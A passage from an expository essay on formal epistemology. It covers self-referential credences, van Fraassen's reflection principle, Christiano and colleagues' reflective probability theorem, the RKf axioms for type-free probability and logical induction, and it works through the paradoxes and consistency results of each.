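This is consistent with the proofs of conservativity. In those proofs, the agent reports what its theory does and doesn't settle, and the report is the same in every world the agent considers possible. The feeling occurs in only some of these worlds. It is an event in the agent's brain or circuits, and so a part of the world that the agent's theory had not described. Adding a description of it doesn't change the agent's credence about the key, because the first two rows of the table still give the key a probability of 0.5. That credence changes only when the agent observes whether the feeling occurs, just as it would if the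 agent opened the drawer.

### Deferring to one's own credences

A credence can also be an internal state that the agent has to discover. An interviewer may sincerely report that two groups of applicants are equally competent, then notice from their own past decisions that they did not believe this. Many philosophers hold that a rational person must mostly know what they believe, since otherwise a bettor could exploit them. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* argues that even gross ignorance of one's beliefs need not lead to a sure loss, and that in cases of implicit bias, uncertainty about one's beliefs can be an advantage.

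Whether such a discovery should change the agent's mind depends on how far it trusts itself. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that we should defer to our future credences:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) = a) = a.

The agent with the key satisfies this principle if it knows that it will update only on the feeling. If it supposes that its later credence will be 0.82, it is supposing that it will have the feeling, and the probability given the feeling is 0.82.

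The usual objection is that credences can change for bad reasons. A drug might make someone confident that they can fly. A person who expects to take it tomorrow should not conclude today that they will probably be able to fly. Similarly, if a pill would raise the agent's credence to 0.82 wherever the key was, supposing that the agent will have that credence gives no evidence about where the key is.

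Van Fraassen regarded the version about the present, P(φ | P(φ) = a) = a, as uncontroversial. If the agent's actual credence in φ is a, then discovering this would leave the credence at a. An agent that satisfies the principle therefore learns nothing about φ by finding out how strongly it believes φ, even if the answer surprises it.

But the principle isn't obviously right. Suppose a witness has credence 0.9 that the person they saw at dusk was a neighbor, and knows that when they are this sure of a face at dusk, they are right only 70% of the time. When the witness notices how sure they are, they should presumably become less sure, and would then have learned something about the neighbor through introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that such cases look incoherent because the witness uses their own judgment to criticize that same judgment.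 Assuming an ideal agent doesn't remove the problem, because even an agent whose thinking is in fact perfect might be uncertain that it is, as Christensen (2007) points out in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*

### "My credence in this sentence is below one half"

The principles so far concern sentences about keys and faces. If P is a function of sentence codes, the diagonal lemma also gives a sentence π provably equivalent to P(π) < 1/2. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) uses such a sentence to show that the laws of probability conflict with exact introspection, the principle that if P(φ) = x, then the agent is certain that P(φ) = x.

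Suppose P(π) is less than 1/2. By introspection, the agent is certain of this. It is also certain that this is equivalent to π, so P(π) is 1, a contradiction. Now suppose P(π) is at least 1/2. Then the agent is certain of that, and so certain that π is false, which makes P(π) equal to 0, also a contradiction.

Such sentences can be about ordinary events. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and Alice can't fake her confidence level. The boss's rule is a bridge premise, so Alice could use introspection to find out whether she will be promoted. But if she finds that her credence is low, she should become sure of the promotion, and then she won't get it. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that an agent should suspend judgment in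 cases like this, where a credence is evidence about the sentence it concerns.

In 2013, Michael Caie argued for a more radical conclusion, that a rational agent must violate the laws of probability to make its credences in π and ¬π as accurate as possible. One argument for obeying these laws is that doing so makes credences more accurate. Caie objected that the agent's credence in π determines whether π is true, so the agent should consider only how accurate each possible credence would be if it adopted that credence. Suppose inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between the agent's credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). If the agent has credence 1/2 in π, then π is false, so the best credence in ¬π is 1 and the total inaccuracy is 1/4. The laws of probability require the two credences to add up to 1, and the lowest total inaccuracy for such a pair is 1/2.

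Caie also considered van Fraassen's view that credences are rational only if they can be calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the sentences with credence 0.8 are true. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains why credences in sentences like π can't be calibrated. If an agent gives all these sentences the same credence, they are all true when that credence is below 1/2 and all false when it is 1/2 or more. So no credence matches the proportion of true sentences.

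Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's way of measuring accuracy would sometimes also require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. She recommends rejecting it and having the agent judge possible credences by how accurate they seem given its current ones. Another option is to weaken the notion of probability. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* assigns some sentences only a range of probabilities and uses a truth predicate to state introspection consistently. But not every law of probability then holds, since an agent may fail to be certain that the liar sentence is either true or not true.

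### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

The contradiction about π requires exact self-knowledge. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that we can keep the ordinary laws of probability if we allow an arbitrarily small error in that self-knowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that can't contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own probability function.

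Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms don't contain the symbol P. A probability function is coherent if we can assign weights to models so that the probability of each sentence is the total weight of the models where it is true. The theorem is that there is a coherent function P, defined on all sentences including those that contain the symbol P, that gives every theorem of T probability 1 and has the following property for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

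if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So the agent is certain of every true statement that places one of its credences strictly between two rational numbers. If we replaced < with ≤, we could choose a = b, and the agent would have to know the exact value of every credence that is a rational number.

The agent's credence in π must now be exactly 1/2. If it were lower, the agent would be certain that it was lower, and hence certain of π. If it were higher, the agent would be certain that π was false. At 1/2, the agent is certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 1/2, but it gives probability 1/2 to its credence being below 1/2.

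*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* outlines the proof. Let A be the set of coherent functions that give T probability 1. For each function P′ in A, consider the functions in A that are certain of all the true interval statements about P′. We need a function that is certain of all the true interval statements about itself. A fixed-point theorem from topology guarantees that one exists, because A is compact and convex (any weighted average of two of its members is also in A). The proof doesn't provide a way to compute the function.

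The theorem guarantees that T's theorems have probability 1, but not that the agent can keep its previous credences in other object-level sentences. A small change to the proof guarantees this too. We start with any coherent credences in object-level sentences that give T probability 1, and let A contain only the functions that agree with them. The fixed-point theorem still applies if, for each P′ in A, some function in A is certain of all the interval statements about P′. Any finite set of these statements concerns only finitely many sentences, so we can make the statements true in any model of T by assigning each of those sentences a suitable rational probability. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the statements, so together they are consistent with every complete description of the world that T allows. We can therefore add them to each description without changing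 its weight. This means the agent can describe its own credences to within any margin of error and still have credence 0.5 that the striped block is on the floor. The interval statements are also conservative over T, for the same reason.

But some of the agent's beliefs about itself are false. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* considers a sentence G that is equivalent to "My credence in G is less than 1". If the credence were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, and hence of G. So its credence in G is 1, which makes G false. The agent is then certain that its credence in G is less than 1 and, for each positive rational number, that the credence falls short of 1 by less than that number. No real number meets all these conditions. When T contains PA, any such agent therefore gives probability zero to the theories in which the numbers are the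 ordinary ones and P stands for an ordinary function. Its credences about arithmetic can still be perfect, because we could have started with credence 1 in every truth about numbers.

According to the *Walkthrough*, the agent also can't be certain of the general statement that all its credences have the interval property, because that certainty leads to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the agent can't even assign a positive probability to the conjunction of its own coherence and a version of the property stated in its own language.

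### Axioms for credences about credences

Christiano's theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but an agent may reason from axioms about its credences without having such a function to consult. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, study what follows from such axioms. "Type-free" means that probability applies to sentences that themselves mention probability. Their basic system, RKf, starts from a theory of the rational numbers that includes PA, with induction extended to formulas containing P. It adds the following principles:

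- Every sentence has a single probability, between 0 and 1.
- A mathematical sentence that doesn't contain P has probability 1 if and only if it is true. This is a scheme, with one axiom for each formula.
- The probability of ¬φ is 1 minus the probability of φ.
- The probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities minus that of "φ and ψ", and is at least as great as the probability of either one.
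- If RKf proves φ, then we may infer P(φ) = 1.

RKf does not include the counterpart of factivity for all sentences. In general, a sentence with probability 1 can be false.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove that RKf is conservative over its background theory of the rational numbers. They begin by interpreting P as a truth predicate, assigning probability 1 to true sentences and 0 to all others. This turns the axioms into theorems of a weakened Friedman-Sheard theory of truth, without the axiom that a "for some" sentence is true if and only if one of its instances is.

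We now show that the weakened theory is conservative. Any one proof applies the rule from φ to "φ is true" only finitely many times, so we can replace the single truth predicate with a finite series of predicates, each applying to sentences that contain only earlier predicates. We then expand a model one predicate at a time. For proofs with codes below some number k, we need only take the true sentences with codes below k and extend them to a complete and consistent set. This set is definable in the model, so induction holds for the new predicate. These expansions satisfy only the theorems with proofs below k, and some models have no expansion that satisfies the whole series of theories, so the argument establishes conservativity in the proof form, as with compositional truth.

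RKf doesn't prove its background theory consistent, even though induction covers P. The earlier proof that PA is consistent relied on a single statement that the agent believes all of PA's axioms, whereas RKf can only show separately for each axiom that it has probability 1.

The proof of this theorem uses an agent whose credences are all 0 or 1, so it doesn't cover RKf with an added report of uncertainty, such as "My credence that the striped block is on the floor is 0.5." Cieśliński and colleagues allow for empirical vocabulary but concentrate on the mathematical case. By the argument from separate vocabularies, the robot still learns nothing from such a report about where the block is, as long as the report is consistent with RKf. The conservativity theorem leaves open whether such reports could yield new theorems about numbers.

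A stronger system, RKσ, does prove new theorems of arithmetic, because it can interpret the full Friedman-Sheard theory. It is based on the real numbers and includes countable additivity, by which the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. The new theorems are all true, but RKσ is ω-inconsistent, for the reason McGee gave in the case of truth. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as an outright contradiction and recommend RKf for work in epistemology.

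RKf is conservative partly because it contains so little introspection. Most of the obvious additions lead to a contradiction.

| Principle | Plain reading | Consistent with RKf? |
|---|---|---|
| If P(φ) = 1, then P(P(φ) = 1) = 1. | If the agent is certain, it is certain that it is. | no |
| If P(P(φ) = 1) = 1, then P(φ) = 1. | If the agent is certain that it is certain, it is. | yes |
| If P(φ) < 1, then P(P(φ) < 1) = 1. | If the agent is not certain, it is certain that it isn't. | no |
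| If P(P(φ) < 1) = 1, then P(φ) < 1. | If the agent is certain that it isn't certain, it isn't. | no |
| P(φ \| P(φ) = a) = a, if P(P(φ) = a) > 0 | The agent defers to its current credence. | no |

The last row is van Fraassen's supposedly uncontroversial principle. To derive the contradiction, let λ be equivalent to "P(λ) < 1". If the agent gave positive probability to P(λ) = 1, the principle would make λ certain on that supposition. But λ is false on that supposition, so the agent must give probability 0 to P(λ) = 1. Since P(λ) = 1 is equivalent to ¬λ, ¬λ also has probability 0, and so P(λ) = 1. Because we have proved P(λ) = 1, the last rule of RKf makes the agent certain of it, which contradicts the probability of 0 derived above.

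These results concern principles that we add as axioms, so the agent must be certain of them. Cieśliński and colleagues note that their proof against the first principle doesn't rule out an agent that happens to satisfy it. Alexander's machines likewise did not know some axioms that were true of them.

### Learning to predict one's own credences

In RKf, the agent gives every mathematical truth probability 1, which no computer program could do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that a program could implement, at least in principle. The agent reasons about a theory Γ, such as PA, while a slow process supplies it with Γ's theorems. On day n it gives each sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), often long before it sees a proof.

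We can think of Pₙ(φ) as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if a program can write down its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such an agent by simulating a market and setting each day's prices so that the traders can't exploit them.

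A program computes the agent's degrees of belief, so "Pₙ(φ) > 0.7" is a sentence of arithmetic, and the agent has a degree of belief in it too. Several theorems describe what the agent learns about itself. They concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down efficiently, and they hold only as n grows.

- **Introspection.** Take any efficiently generated bounds aₙ and bₙ, and margins δₙ that shrink to zero. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, the agent gives "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ. If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the bounds by at least δₙ, it gives this sentence a probability below εₙ.
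- **Paradox resistance.** Let p be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, and let χₙ be a sentence for which Γ proves χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < p. Then Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p.
- **No expected net update.** The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the agent's current expectation of its probability for φₙ on a given later day approaches zero.

The introspection theorem has the same kind of safety margin as Christiano's interval property, but here the agent has to learn the pattern, and it may not have done so yet for a given sentence on a given day.

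To see how the agent deals with paradoxes, let p be 0.8. A share in χₙ pays $1 if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 80 cents and sell if it were clearly above. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and it looks 80% likely to fall just below.

The self-trust theorem is a version of van Fraassen's principle that avoids the contradiction in RKf. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least about p. In the exact statement, "above p" is a matter of degree. Let I be a quantity that is 0 if the later probability is at most pₙ and rises continuously to 1 as that probability exceeds pₙ by a small margin. Let Eₙ be the agent's expectation on day n, and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise.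 Then, up to an error that vanishes as n grows,

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × I) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(I).

With a sharp cutoff, the principle would fail for a sentence φₙ equivalent to "My later probability for φₙ will be below 0.5". If the agent supposes that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, φₙ is false. But if it supposes only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φₙ a probability of about 0.5. The agent can therefore trust its future self in general and still expect to know better than its future self about certain paradoxes.

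A logical inductor also comes to trust Γ, by induction from experience rather than by proof. If Γ is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor gives on day n to "Γ has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. But the probability it gives to "Γ has no proof of a contradiction of any length" stays away from both 0 and 1, even in the limit.

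The agent's self-knowledge adds no theorems to Γ, because P, like Prov, is only an abbreviation for an arithmetical formula. In the limit, the agent gives probability 1 to sentences Γ proves, 0 to sentences Γ refutes, and something in between to all others, so introspection can't make it certain of any of those others.

It could still affect how probable the agent finds such a sentence. None of these theorems compares a logical inductor with one that doesn't consider its own prices, so they don't show that the probabilities of other sentences would be the same. That comparison is also hard to define. With a primitive K, we could take the old theory and remove every sentence about the agent. But a logical inductor's prices are the outputs of a program, so sentences about them are part of the arithmetic it is trying to learn.
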